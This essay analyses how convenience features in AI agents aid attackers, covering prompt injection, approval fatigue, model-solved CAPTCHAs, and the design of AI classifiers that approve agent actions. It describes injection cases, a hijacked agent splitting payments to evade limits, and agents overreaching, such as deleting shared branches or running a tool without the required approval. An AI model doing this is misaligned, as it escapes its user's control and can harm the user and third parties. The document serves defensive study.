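# Convenience features in AI assistants that help honest users and attackers alike

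## What friction does, and when it is worth its cost

An AI assistant is a computer program that tries to fulfil requests made in ordinary language. Early assistants mostly wrote replies, but many now also run commands, browse the web, send messages or buy things. An AI system that takes actions with tools is called an *agent*. *Friction* is any step, delay, check or cost between a user's wish and its fulfilment, such as a password, a form, a waiting period or an "approve" button. Companies that sell agents want to remove friction so that users have as little to do as possible. Most friction is only a nuisance, but some also slows people who mean harm, often without anyone having planned it. Removing that friction makes an attacker's work easier as well as pleasing honest customers.

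Without an assistant, a customer who gets an electricity bill by email opens the message, checks the amount, signs in to the bank, looks up the supplier's account number, reads a summary screen and presses a button. A customer who has forgotten the bank password has to reset it first, perhaps by phone. An assistant can shorten nearly all of this. Lasting memory stores the supplier's account number and the customer's usual payment method, so nobody has to look them up again. Tool use lets the assistant open the mailbox and the payment page. The summary screen is a *confirmation prompt*, a request that the user approve an action before the agent takes it, and a company can remove it or show it less often. *Fast-track approval*, which grants an account, loan or reset with fewer checks than normal, shortens the password reset.

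Each of those steps also gave someone a chance to notice a problem. A customer who looks up the account number may see that it differs from last month's, and the person on the phone may realize that the caller is not the customer.

Companies replace the steps they remove with other safeguards. One is the *sandbox*, an enclosed environment that limits which files and network addresses an agent can reach. Another is *automatic approval*, in which a second AI model, instead of the user, decides whether to allow an action. The most attractive replacement, when it can be found, is *selective friction*, which hinders attackers much more than honest users. It is often harder than it looks to tell whether a given step qualifies.

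### Four routes of abuse

Attackers can turn the bill-paying assistant to their own ends in four ways, and the removed steps matter differently to each.

In *hijacking*, an outsider steers an honest user's assistant, usually by *prompt injection*, which means planting instructions in content that an AI reads to make it act against its user. The email with the bill might contain text addressed to the assistant that names a different account for the payment. In *impersonation*, the attacker passes as an honest user, for instance by getting through the password reset and then giving the assistant orders from the customer's account. In *persuasion*, the attacker calls the customer, claims to be the supplier, and gets the customer to order the harmful payment, without tampering with the assistant or the account. In *direct misuse*, the attacker is a customer who uses the product for harm from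 their own account, for instance to write and send thousands of fake bills.

| Feature | Routes it helps most | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting memory | Hijacking, impersonation | A planted instruction can outlive the conversation in which it arrived; an intruder finds the user's details already stored |
| Tools used without supervision | Hijacking, impersonation, direct misuse | Whoever controls the assistant can send, pay or delete, and can do it at scale |
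| Fewer confirmations | Hijacking, persuasion | The user never sees the altered payment, or has no pause in which to think again |
| Fast-track approval | Impersonation, direct misuse | A stranger needs less proof to take over an account, or to open a new one |

AI agents can cause harm even when nobody is attacking them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the checks around the company's coding agent, lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may be overeager and go beyond what the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake about what an action will affect. A prompt injection may have redirected it. Or the model may pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic had not seen this in practice at the time of writing. Only prompt injection involves an outside attacker. A confirmation prompt can guard against the other causes too,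 so a company that removes one because attacks are rare may also be removing its defence against ordinary mistakes.

### When asking is worth the interruption

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) treats the choice of whether a machine should act, ask or do nothing as a problem of expected utility, meaning the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email, estimated the chance that the user would want to schedule a meeting from the message, and could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment. LookOut learned to make this estimate from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

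Horvitz considers four outcomes, depending on whether the user wants the service and whether the program acts. Compared with doing nothing, B is the gain from acting when the user wants the service, and C is the harm from acting when the user does not. Acting has the higher expected value when the probability that the user wants the service exceeds C / (B + C). If an unwanted action does nine times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the program should be at least 90 percent sure that the user wants the service before acting.

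A third option is to ask the user, which is usually a little worse than acting when the user wants the service, because the question is a bother, and better than acting when the user doesn't. This option replaces the single threshold with two. LookOut did nothing below the lower threshold, asked between the two, and acted above the upper one. The thresholds also changed with circumstances. An unwanted interruption is more disruptive when the user is deep in other work, so the threshold for acting should then be higher.

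The same reasoning yields a rule for confirmation prompts as a security measure. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, L the loss if it is, d the chance that the user catches the harm when asked, and c the cost of the interruption. An agent that acts without asking leaves an expected loss of p × L. An agent that asks leaves p × (1 − d) × L, because some harmful actions get past the user, and adds c every time. Subtracting one from the other gives the condition under which asking pays:

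p × d × L > c

Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful (p = 0.001), a harmful action costs $2,000, and each interruption costs the user 20 cents. If the user catches one harmful action in five (d = 0.20), a prompt saves an average of 40 cents, so the agent should ask. If the danger is the same but a less attentive user catches only one in twenty (d = 0.05), the prompt saves 10 cents, which is less than it costs. The break-even point is d = 0.10.

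Those two values of d are plausible. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This decline in attention as a person answers more confirmation prompts is called *approval fatigue*. The full burden of a prompt is therefore greater than c, because each prompt also makes the next one a little less likely to work.

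In the second case, the agent is right to stop asking, but it still carries an expected loss of $2 per action, ten times the cost of the prompt. The prompt no longer prevents enough of that loss to justify its cost, so the risk is left for some other defence to deal with.

The assistant can also refuse the action outright, which corresponds to "do nothing" in Horvitz's scheme. Suppose a harmless action is worth $10 to the user, and a refusal forfeits that. Asking is then better than refusing as long as p is below (10 − c) / (10 + (1 − d) × L). With an attentive user (d = 0.20), asking is the best of the three options when p is between 0.05 percent and about 0.61 percent. With an inattentive user (d = 0.05), that range narrows to between 0.20 percent and about 0.51 percent. As users become less attentive, the assistant should therefore take more actions without asking and also refuse more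 actions outright.

The interruption cost c has at least two parts. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that lacks a piece of information and can either keep searching for it or ask a person. Asking incurs a fee, which represents the person's attention, and a waiting cost, because the person may not respond at once. The agent should search again only while the chance of success, multiplied by the fee and waiting cost it would save, justifies the cost of another search. When the fee is small, the agent should ask immediately and keep searching while it waits. The paper's questions are about what the user wants rather than about danger, but the wait matters for both, since an agent that stops for approval at midnight may sit idle until morning.

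Asking for confirmation more often can save time. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and Gupta (2025) first watched eight people supervise agents on multi-step tasks and saw a recurring pattern in which the person confirms, diagnoses an error, corrects it, and then redoes the steps that followed. They built a model that places confirmations where they minimise the expected total time, and tested it with 48 people. Compared with a single confirmation at the end, the intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54 percent, and 81 percent of participants preferred them. The study concerned agents' mistakes, with no attacker present, but it suggests that some confirmations help honest users.

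The rule assumes that the person who answers the prompt does not want the harm, which is not true of all four routes. It is true of hijacking, where a customer who sees a strange account number has every reason to refuse. In persuasion, the customer believes the story and will probably approve, so d is low however carefully they read. In impersonation, the prompt goes to the attacker unless it is sent to a phone or another channel the attacker does not control. In direct misuse, the customer will approve everything. For these last two routes, d is close to zero, so no confirmation prompt inside the product is worth having as a defence.

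### Rare harms and false alarms

If people are poor at reading hundreds of prompts, one remedy is to have software pick out the suspicious actions first. The software's *recall* is the share of harmful actions it catches, and its *false positive rate* is the share of harmless actions it wrongly blocks. Both numbers can look excellent even when most of the alarms are false, because harmful actions are so rare. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

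Suppose an agent takes 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. A check with 90 percent recall catches 90 of them. If its false positive rate is 0.4 percent, the figure Anthropic measured for its own automatic approval on 10,000 real actions by employees' agents, the check also stops about 4,000 of the 999,900 harmless actions. About one in 45 of the roughly 4,090 alarms is then real.

Better recall would hardly change this, since a check that caught all 100 harmful actions would still produce about 40 false alarms for each real one. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth, 0.04 percent, would leave about 400 false alarms, and more than one alarm in six would be real. Anthropic's system begins with a fast filter that has a false positive rate of 8.5 percent when used alone. At that rate, with the same 90 percent recall, the million actions would produce about 85,000 false alarms, and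 only one alarm in about 945 would be real. Anthropic adds a slower second stage largely to remove these false alarms.

One real alarm in 45 is still far better than no check, since only one in 10,000 of all actions is harmful. Under the earlier assumptions of a $2,000 loss and a 20-cent interruption, a prompt before every one of the million actions would cost users $200,000 in interruptions. A person who never missed a harmful action would save the same amount, and a person who caught one in twenty would save $10,000. If the agent asks only about the 4,090 flagged actions, the interruptions cost about $818, and the same inattentive person saves $9,000.

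Blocking the flagged actions without asking does even better on these figures. It prevents $180,000 of loss and gives up about $40,000 in blocked harmless actions, if each is worth $10. The flagged actions have a 2.2 percent chance of being harmful, well above the range where asking was the best choice. A wrong block can also cost much less than $10. In Anthropic's design, a blocked agent usually looks for another way to do the task, so a false alarm tends to result in one retry.

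The weakest assumption in the arithmetic is that the check's recall is fixed. If the ten harmful actions it misses in the example were accidents, it would probably miss next month's accidents at a similar rate. But an attacker who can experiment will look for actions the check misses and then send more of them, so recall measured on accidents, or on last year's attacks, may overstate the share of new attacks the check will catch.

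### Why people skip the checks

Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that users who ignore security advice are making a sensible trade-off, though security specialists have often blamed laziness or ignorance when users click through warnings. Everyone who follows a piece of advice spends effort on it every day, but only the few who would otherwise have become victims benefit. If following the advice lowers the yearly chance of becoming a victim by Δp, and a victim suffers harm H, the advice is worth following only when the effort it takes each year is less than Δp × H. This closely resembles the rule for asking, with the user's effort in place of c.

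Suppose an attack hits 1 percent of users a year and each victim loses ten hours clearing up. Herley calculates that even advice that prevents every attack wastes more time than it saves if following it takes more than 0.98 seconds a day. His main practical case is phishing, in which a fake site imitates a bank or shop to collect passwords. He estimates that phishing claimed 0.37 percent of users a year, which at ten hours per victim averages 2.22 minutes per user. Inspecting web addresses for a minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, about 164 times the average loss from phishing.

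Herley put a price on this by valuing an hour at $14.50, twice the US minimum wage, for each of 180 million American adults online. A minute a day then costs $15.9 billion a year, against an estimated $60 million in direct phishing losses. Security advice, he wrote, "treats as free a resource that is actually worth $2.6 billion an hour". (At his wage, the 20 cents assumed for a confirmation prompt buys about 50 seconds. A quick click is cheaper than that, but a quick click also catches less.)

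Herley found that the base-rate problem was most extreme for certificate warnings, which browsers display when they cannot verify a website's identity. Phishing sites hardly ever triggered them, because they used either valid certificates or none. Legitimate sites with expired or mismatched certificates triggered them all the time. Herley could find no evidence that such a warning had saved a single user, and concluded that practically all of the warnings people saw were false alarms, which means that users who learn from experience to click past them are right to do so.

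This argument is limited because the person who answers the prompt may not bear most of the loss. In Herley's account, banks absorbed nearly all the direct losses from online fraud. For unauthorised electronic transfers, US rules capped the customer's liability at $50 if the customer reported the loss within two days of discovering it. Under the rule for asking, with a $2,000 loss, p = 0.001 and d = 0.20, a prompt is worth 40 cents to the bank and the customer together, but only one cent to a customer who stands to lose $50. The customer therefore has good reason to resent a 20-cent interruption that the bank has good reason to want. A hijacked assistant can also harm people who had no chance to answer the prompt, such as an employer whose files it sends out or friends who receive messages in the user's name.

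So a user's impatience is good evidence about c but poor evidence about L. Even so, the advice Herley criticized isn't worth following. His comparison for phishing includes the banks' direct losses as well as the users', and a minute a day of each user's time still costs more than 200 times as much as those losses. The objection matters where harm to others is large or hasn't been counted.

A second reservation is that p, the rate of harm, may be low because of the very check that someone proposes to remove. Herley could mostly set this aside because most users were already ignoring the advice without apparent ill effect. A company that removes a check everyone had to pass cannot assume that harm will stay low without it.

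Herley did not conclude that people should go unprotected. One of his recommendations was to aim education at the people most at risk, so that the burden falls on roughly those who benefit. Selective friction extends this idea and is meant to put the burden on the attacker.

### Friction that costs attackers more

A step counts as selective friction only if it is a small burden for honest users but costs attackers enough to make their business unprofitable. *Broken Gates* (2026), a study of defences against automated web traffic, applies the second requirement to CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. It states that their security depends on making automated access cost more than it earns.

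CAPTCHAs were once a good example of useful friction. A person could read a few warped letters in seconds, but programs could not do it reliably, so anyone who wanted 10,000 fake accounts had to pay people to type. Bots later became faster and more accurate than people. For *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs and compared the results with published attacks. On distorted text, people took 9 to 15 seconds and were 50 to 84 percent accurate, while bots took less than a second and were 99.8 percent accurate. The human accuracy figure is rough because it is based on whether participants agreed with one another. It rises if capitalization is ignored, but stays below the bots' accuracy. CAPTCHAs also made some honest users give up, a problem attackers did not have. In a follow-up study, 174 of the 574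 people who started quit before the end, and those who met the puzzles while creating an account were more than twice as likely to quit as those whose stated task was to solve CAPTCHAs.

Picture puzzles remained effective for longer. The most widely used are Google's reCAPTCHA puzzles, which ask visitors to select, for example, every square with a bicycle. In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) passed 92.6 percent of 500 real reCAPTCHA sessions using free models on an ordinary laptop. They used fresh browsers with no Google account signed in, so that a good reputation could not let the program through. An earlier system they describe used a paid model that cost 2.4 cents per puzzle and was 60.7 percent accurate, or about four cents per puzzle solved. That was already little compared with the value of many fake accounts. Free models remove the charge per puzzle, and Sivakorn and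 Gottlieb suggest that visual CAPTCHAs may no longer be useful.

Results vary more across other designs. Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, tested eight models on ten types of CAPTCHA. Four models solved every distorted-text puzzle. Across all ten types, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 90 percent and the weakest 9.4 percent. Success fell when the test also required a believable trail of clicks and drags behind each correct answer. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) similarly found that people and agents scored alike on two kinds of picture puzzle but could still be told apart by their patterns of clicking. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) reported in February that models set to reason at length needed 16 to 77 minutes for a single complex puzzle of a new design, which people finished in under a minute. That friction is selective because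 it slows models far more than people, though newer models may well have closed the gap.

Watching how visitors behave, instead of giving them a puzzle, requires almost no effort from honest users, but *Broken Gates* describes a difficulty with it. A sign of trustworthiness has to be common among honest users, or requiring it will shut many of them out. If attackers can acquire or imitate the sign about as easily as honest users can, it doesn't distinguish between them.

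CAPTCHAs were meant to tell people from programs, on the assumption that unwelcome visitors would be programs. But an honest customer may also use a program, such as an AI assistant sent to pay the electricity bill. A CAPTCHA that still worked perfectly would block that assistant along with a spammer's.

A payment delay, by contrast, works by removing urgency. Suppose a bank holds the first payment to any new recipient for a few hours. A customer whose bill is due next week barely notices. But a scammer who has told that customer to pay within the hour or lose the account needs the customer not to stop and think, or call someone who would recognise the trick. Better AI does not restore the urgency, because the hold doesn't test a skill that AI could acquire. The hold mostly hinders whoever needs the money to move fast, which is usually the scammer. However, it can also cause real problems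 for a tenant who must send a deposit by noon, and a patient scammer can coach a victim through the wait. How well the hold targets scammers therefore depends on its length and which payments it covers.

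## Confirmation prompts and why people stop reading them

Whether a confirmation prompt is worthwhile depends largely on d, the chance that the user catches a harmful action when asked. Much of the evidence on d comes from coding agents, which write and run software on a programmer's own computer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reports that 15 of 21 agent products ask users to approve individual actions as they come up. A single task in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can bring dozens of these prompts.

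### What a prompt shows and what an answer permits

When Claude Code wants to run a shell command, the user sees a short description such as "Run the test suite", the command itself, `npm test`, and up to four choices: approve the command once, approve it and don't ask again about commands that begin the same way, let a second AI model handle approvals, or refuse. According to Anthropic's documentation, "don't ask again" normally saves a rule that applies to every later session in the same project. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, users can approve an action once or, as OpenAI describes it, approve that type of action for the rest of the session.

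Users can also turn the prompts off. Claude Code's bypass mode skips nearly all of them, and "full access" in OpenAI's Codex removes the sandbox as well. Since August 2026, Anthropic has also moved its defaults away from prompts, and according to its documentation, new sessions now usually start with the second AI model.

A saved rule can allow much more than the action the user first approved. In Claude Code, a rule for `git log *` only lets the agent view a project's history, but `git *` lets it run every command of the version-control program git, including those that discard work. A rule for `python *` lets it run any program it can write in Python, which can do nearly anything. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, describe a user who wants an agent to answer a product enquiry and chooses "always allow" for a file-search tool so the agent can find the prices. Later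 the agent uses the same permission to search the user's whole home folder, and it emails out sensitive files. The rule saves the user some clicks, but anyone who later hijacks the agent can use the same permission.

Even a one-time approval can cover more than the user sees, because a command's effect often depends on files that the prompt doesn't display. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinary build command in a project that relies on malicious outside code. The command can read the user's private login key and alter the computer's settings, but the prompt shows only a request to build the project, so reading it carefully doesn't help. A prompt for a long command can also show too much. In another of the paper's examples, the prompt for replacing one word in a file showed a script with several steps, which few people would stop to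 work through.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

Anthropic's August 2026 experiment measured d directly. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

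Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6 percent) refused, while Anthropic's AI reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' figure is an average across the decline already described, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

Approval fatigue may explain only part of the decline. Each tester saw just one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may include more who clicked quickly from the start. Fatigue within a session also can't explain most of the misses, since about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even when it appeared early. Perhaps they brought the habit of approving prompts without reading them from their ordinary work, or didn't understand what the command would do.

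It is hard to say how well the 13.6 percent figure applies to real work. The testers had none of their own files or projects at risk, which gave them less reason to read closely. But they knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and every session included a dangerous command, which is probably more often than most programmers encounter one. Anthropic paid for the study and published it to support making the AI reviewer the default in a product it sells, so an independent replication would be useful.

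People did much better in a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed over 40,000 runs with 409,000 decisions and found that the average player missed about one threat in three. However, about 34 percent of the commands were threats, and players knew to expect them. Expectation may not explain the whole gap, because the commands, the players and the time pressure all differed from Anthropic's study. Still, d probably falls as real dangers become rarer among the prompts, and they are very rare in ordinary work.

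Players missed 11.7 percent of blatantly destructive commands, such as one that erases the whole disk, but 35 percent of commands that reached outside the task, such as one that reads stored credentials. The most-missed threat was `npm run analyze`, which runs whatever script the project has filed under the name "analyze". In the game, that script sent data to an outside address, and 64.7 percent of players approved the command even though the agent's log displayed the script just above the prompt.

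Players also blocked a lot of harmless work. They refused 45 percent of requests to run a routine command that clears out old build files. Although 35.2 percent of players caught every threat, only 20.8 percent did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

### What users do in their own work

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, and in August the figure was 97 percent. These rates are weaker evidence of inattention than they seem, because if one action in a thousand is harmful, a user who reads every prompt perfectly and refuses only the harmful actions will still approve 99.9 percent. The rise since March could reflect more fatigue, better agents or a different mix of users.

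In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project without editing it, then writes out what it proposes to do. The user can approve the plan or send it back for more work. Users reject 39 percent of plans, compared with 3 percent of single actions. The user sees a plan once, in plain language, and can judge whether it matches what they wanted. Commands are harder to judge because the user has to predict their effects on a computer, and they come up for approval far more often.

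So people do still read some of what agents show them, but that doesn't mean they would spot an attack in a plan. Rejecting a plan is an ordinary part of working out a task, and most rejections are probably about preference rather than danger. An agent can also be hijacked after the user has approved the plan, when it opens a file or web page containing planted instructions.

Many users have opted out of at least some prompts. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. It also reported that 5 percent allow every shell command and another 43 percent have rules for interpreters such as Python, which in practice allow about as much. The wording leaves it unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions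 began in bypass mode. Anthropic also found that 62 percent of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure is less alarming than the others because it includes people who clicked "don't ask again" once, for a harmless test command, as well as people who turned off every prompt.

Programmers' own accounts are mixed. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate, since people rarely notice their own habits. But 76.6 percent said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.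 Most seem to be rationing their attention, which is sensible if they can recognise the requests that deserve it, but the game suggests that they often can't.

Some users turn confirmation prompts off altogether. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm to someone, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. User review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to approve actions automatically, so no prompt appeared. In 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge by (some reports fall into both groups). Public reports can't show how often prompts prevent damage, because hardly anyone reports a deletion they refused.

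### Do too many prompts make users less safe?

OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) argues that users frustrated by confirmation prompts can end up less protected in three ways. Some switch to full access, which removes both the sandbox and the prompts. Others write rules so broad that nearly everything can run outside the sandbox. Within OpenAI, a "sizable minority" of users allowed every command that begins with "python", and one settings file always allowed a command that starts Codex with its protections off. Users who keep the prompts may approve actions they don't understand, because they lack the expertise or are tired of reviewing.

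If this is right, the share of harmful actions that users catch (d) should be averaged over all users, including those who no longer see prompts. Suppose users who see prompts catch 13.6 percent of harmful actions, and a quarter of users are in bypass mode and catch none. The average is then about 10 percent. The loss is greater if bypass mode also takes users out of the sandbox.

The usage figures and the 80 reports with automatic approval support the claim that people turn protections off, but they are less conclusive about why. Some users would want an agent that never stops to ask, even if prompts were rare, and nobody has measured how many would turn the protections back on if prompts became less frequent. OpenAI, like Anthropic, sells an AI reviewer as the remedy.

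The argument is stronger against badly chosen prompts than against prompts in general. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, 720 went beyond the sandbox and would have interrupted the user in manual mode. The AI reviewer refused seven of them. If the reviewer was roughly right, about 99 in 100 of those prompts would have been for actions that nobody needed to stop. That is close to what Herley found with browser certificate warnings. It also fits the advice in OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* that developers who see too many mundane requests should first adjust the sandbox to cover the common safe work.

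Fewer prompts alone may not restore attention. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. The prompts described each action in plain language. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the overreach. A second group saw only ten prompts, because a model had already let eight legitimate actions through. This group still saw all seven overreaching actions and blocked 53.9 percent of them, so removing nearly half the prompts brought no visible gain. However, eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and the study offers little evidence about how a programmer responds to the two-hundredth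 prompt.

Both groups still did far better than Anthropic's testers. Plain language and the much higher share of actions worth refusing may be part of the reason. The comparison is loose, because overreach isn't always harmful. In the first group, 88 percent let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers might welcome, while only 21 percent let it post publicly that the user was away.

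### What better prompts achieve

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, cite a 2013 study of browser warnings by Akhawe and Felt for the point that a warning's effectiveness depends strongly on its design. They then tested this for agents. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals, but instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into the report. The confirmation prompt then asks whether to send the report to the auditor, who is an approved recipient, and nothing in the request looks wrong.

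Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four versions of the prompt.

| What the volunteer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
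| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last version put the user's restriction at the top and stated the combined effect in a sentence. In this case, the attachment contained raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether the last version worked better than the plain log. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful approvals, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more.

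Better prompts also take longer to read and lead people to refuse more harmless actions. Under the earlier assumptions (one action in a thousand is harmful, the harm costs $2,000, and a harmless action is worth $10), replacing the short description with the last version prevents about 62 cents of loss per action. But it costs about 65 cents, 58 from refused harmless actions and 7 from reading time at Herley's wage, so there is no net gain. If one action in a hundred is harmful, the same change prevents about $6.17 of loss for the same 65 cents. These estimates are rough, because the figure for harmless actions is based on a difference of seven decisions, and people would probably catch a smaller share of harmful requests if such requests were rare. Still, they suggest that a detailed prompt is worth showing only when something else has already marked the action as risky.

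Users can instead settle many decisions at once. Yan's third group wrote standing rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. This group blocked only about 40 percent of the overreach, the worst result of the three groups. People seem reluctant to commit in advance, and having written the rule may make them more trusting when the request arrives, though the study can't establish that.

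Li and colleagues' software, ConLeash, lets users set rules at the moment of a request instead of in advance. It offers narrow versions of "always allow", such as permission to search one folder, and doesn't prompt again until the agent tries to go further. In a trial with 16 people, participants chose these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they chose unlimited ones in an ordinary interface, and 15 of the 16 preferred ConLeash. On 984 recorded sequences of agent actions, it let 98.3 percent of harmless actions through without a prompt and flagged 99.4 percent of actions that exceeded what the user had granted. ConLeash increases the share of prompts that deserve an answer, but it still asks the user about many of the flagged actions, so the protection depends on the user's answer.

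*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) supports this approach with a simulation that assumes each prompt makes the next approval more likely. In the simulation, cutting the number of prompts helps only if the remaining prompts are the ones that matter. The paper also illustrates how an attacker might exploit a system that doesn't ask about small actions. When the rules set no limit on total spending, a hijacked agent could split a large payment into small ones and succeed every time, but the attack always failed when the total was limited.

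An assistant can also ask some questions after it acts. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user has seen a list of what the agent added, altered and deleted. It asks beforehand only about sensitive access, such as reading a private key, because undoing an action can't make a leaked secret private again. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed the damage themselves. In the other three, the changes were held until the user decided what to do. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as usual, with fewer interruptions. The user judges effects instead of commands, and does so only once, much as with a plan, but still has to read the list.

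Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents. As of mid-2026, the commercial agents mostly left users to choose between frequent prompts and an AI reviewer they could barely see or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that needed permission, and users could not approve actions in advance. In the Claude chatbot, a tool set to "Needs approval" sometimes ran without asking. In one case, Claude created an email draft and then explained that it had inferred permission from the user's request. A user who relies on that setting may believe they are making decisions that the model has already made.

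## Approval by a second AI model instead of the user

Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review now let a second AI model answer most of the prompts that people have stopped reading. In the earlier rule, automatic approval reduces c, the burden of an interruption, to nearly zero because users don't have to stop working. It also replaces d, the share of harmful actions the user catches, with the model's recall. Whether that is a good exchange depends on whether the user would otherwise have read the prompt closely, clicked through it or turned prompts off.

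### How auto mode decides

In an example Anthropic adapted from its log of internal incidents, a programmer asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a project, stored on the programmer's own computer or on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the shared branches, picked those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them.

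In auto mode, an action like this goes through a fixed series of checks. Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, run immediately, as do commands that match a narrow rule the user saved earlier. Auto mode ignores broad saved rules such as `python *`, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review. Next, the agent may create and edit files inside the project folder without review. Programmers usually keep a project under version control, which records every change, so they can inspect these edits later. Everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer, goes to the *classifier*, the second model, which allows or blocks it. The classifier therefore reviews the command to delete the shared branches.

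Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the product's current documentation, adds some exceptions. The classifier reviews changes to certain protected files even inside the project, and the user is asked about the agent's first attempt to read a file outside the project folder.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because the agent might mistakenly write that the branches belong to it or that the user has implicitly agreed, which could lead the classifier to approve an action it should block. Anthropic also removes tool outputs, such as web pages and file contents, because they can contain prompt injections. The classifier rarely needs this material. For example, if an agent tries to send a project's passwords to an unknown address, the action conflicts with the user's request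 whatever prompted it.

In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and tool results made the classifier worse at catching overreach, perhaps because a longer record is harder to judge. When the classifier saw only the actions, it missed the fewest cases but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. With the combination Anthropic chose, if the agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

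The agent still reads the web pages, so a separate scanner checks incoming content and attaches a warning to anything that looks like a prompt injection. A successful attack has to get past the scanner, steer the agent despite any warning, and produce an action accepted by the classifier, which hasn't read the attacker's text.

The classifier is instructed to judge what a command does, however it is worded. If the agent writes a program and then runs it, the classifier has to judge the program. The classifier also treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. The programmer asked for a clean-up and may have meant only the branches on their own computer, so the classifier should block the deletion.

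The second model checks each action in two stages. In the first, it gives only a yes or no, with an instruction to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews the same record again and reasons in writing before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so few need the slower reasoning.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the decision. Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and the user is asked to approve actions again. Without this limit, an agent, or an attacker who had hijacked it, could keep trying variations until one got through.

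When an agent runs unattended, nobody is there to answer an approval prompt. In March 2026, Anthropic described ending such a run once it reached the limit on blocked actions. According to the current documentation, the blocked action still doesn't go ahead, but the agent keeps working. This helps a user who wants the job finished by morning, but it also removes the limit on how many times a hijacked agent can try.

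### The March 2026 tests

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions: ordinary ones by its employees' agents, real cases in which an agent overreached, and invented attempts to send data to outsiders.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreach missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
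| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

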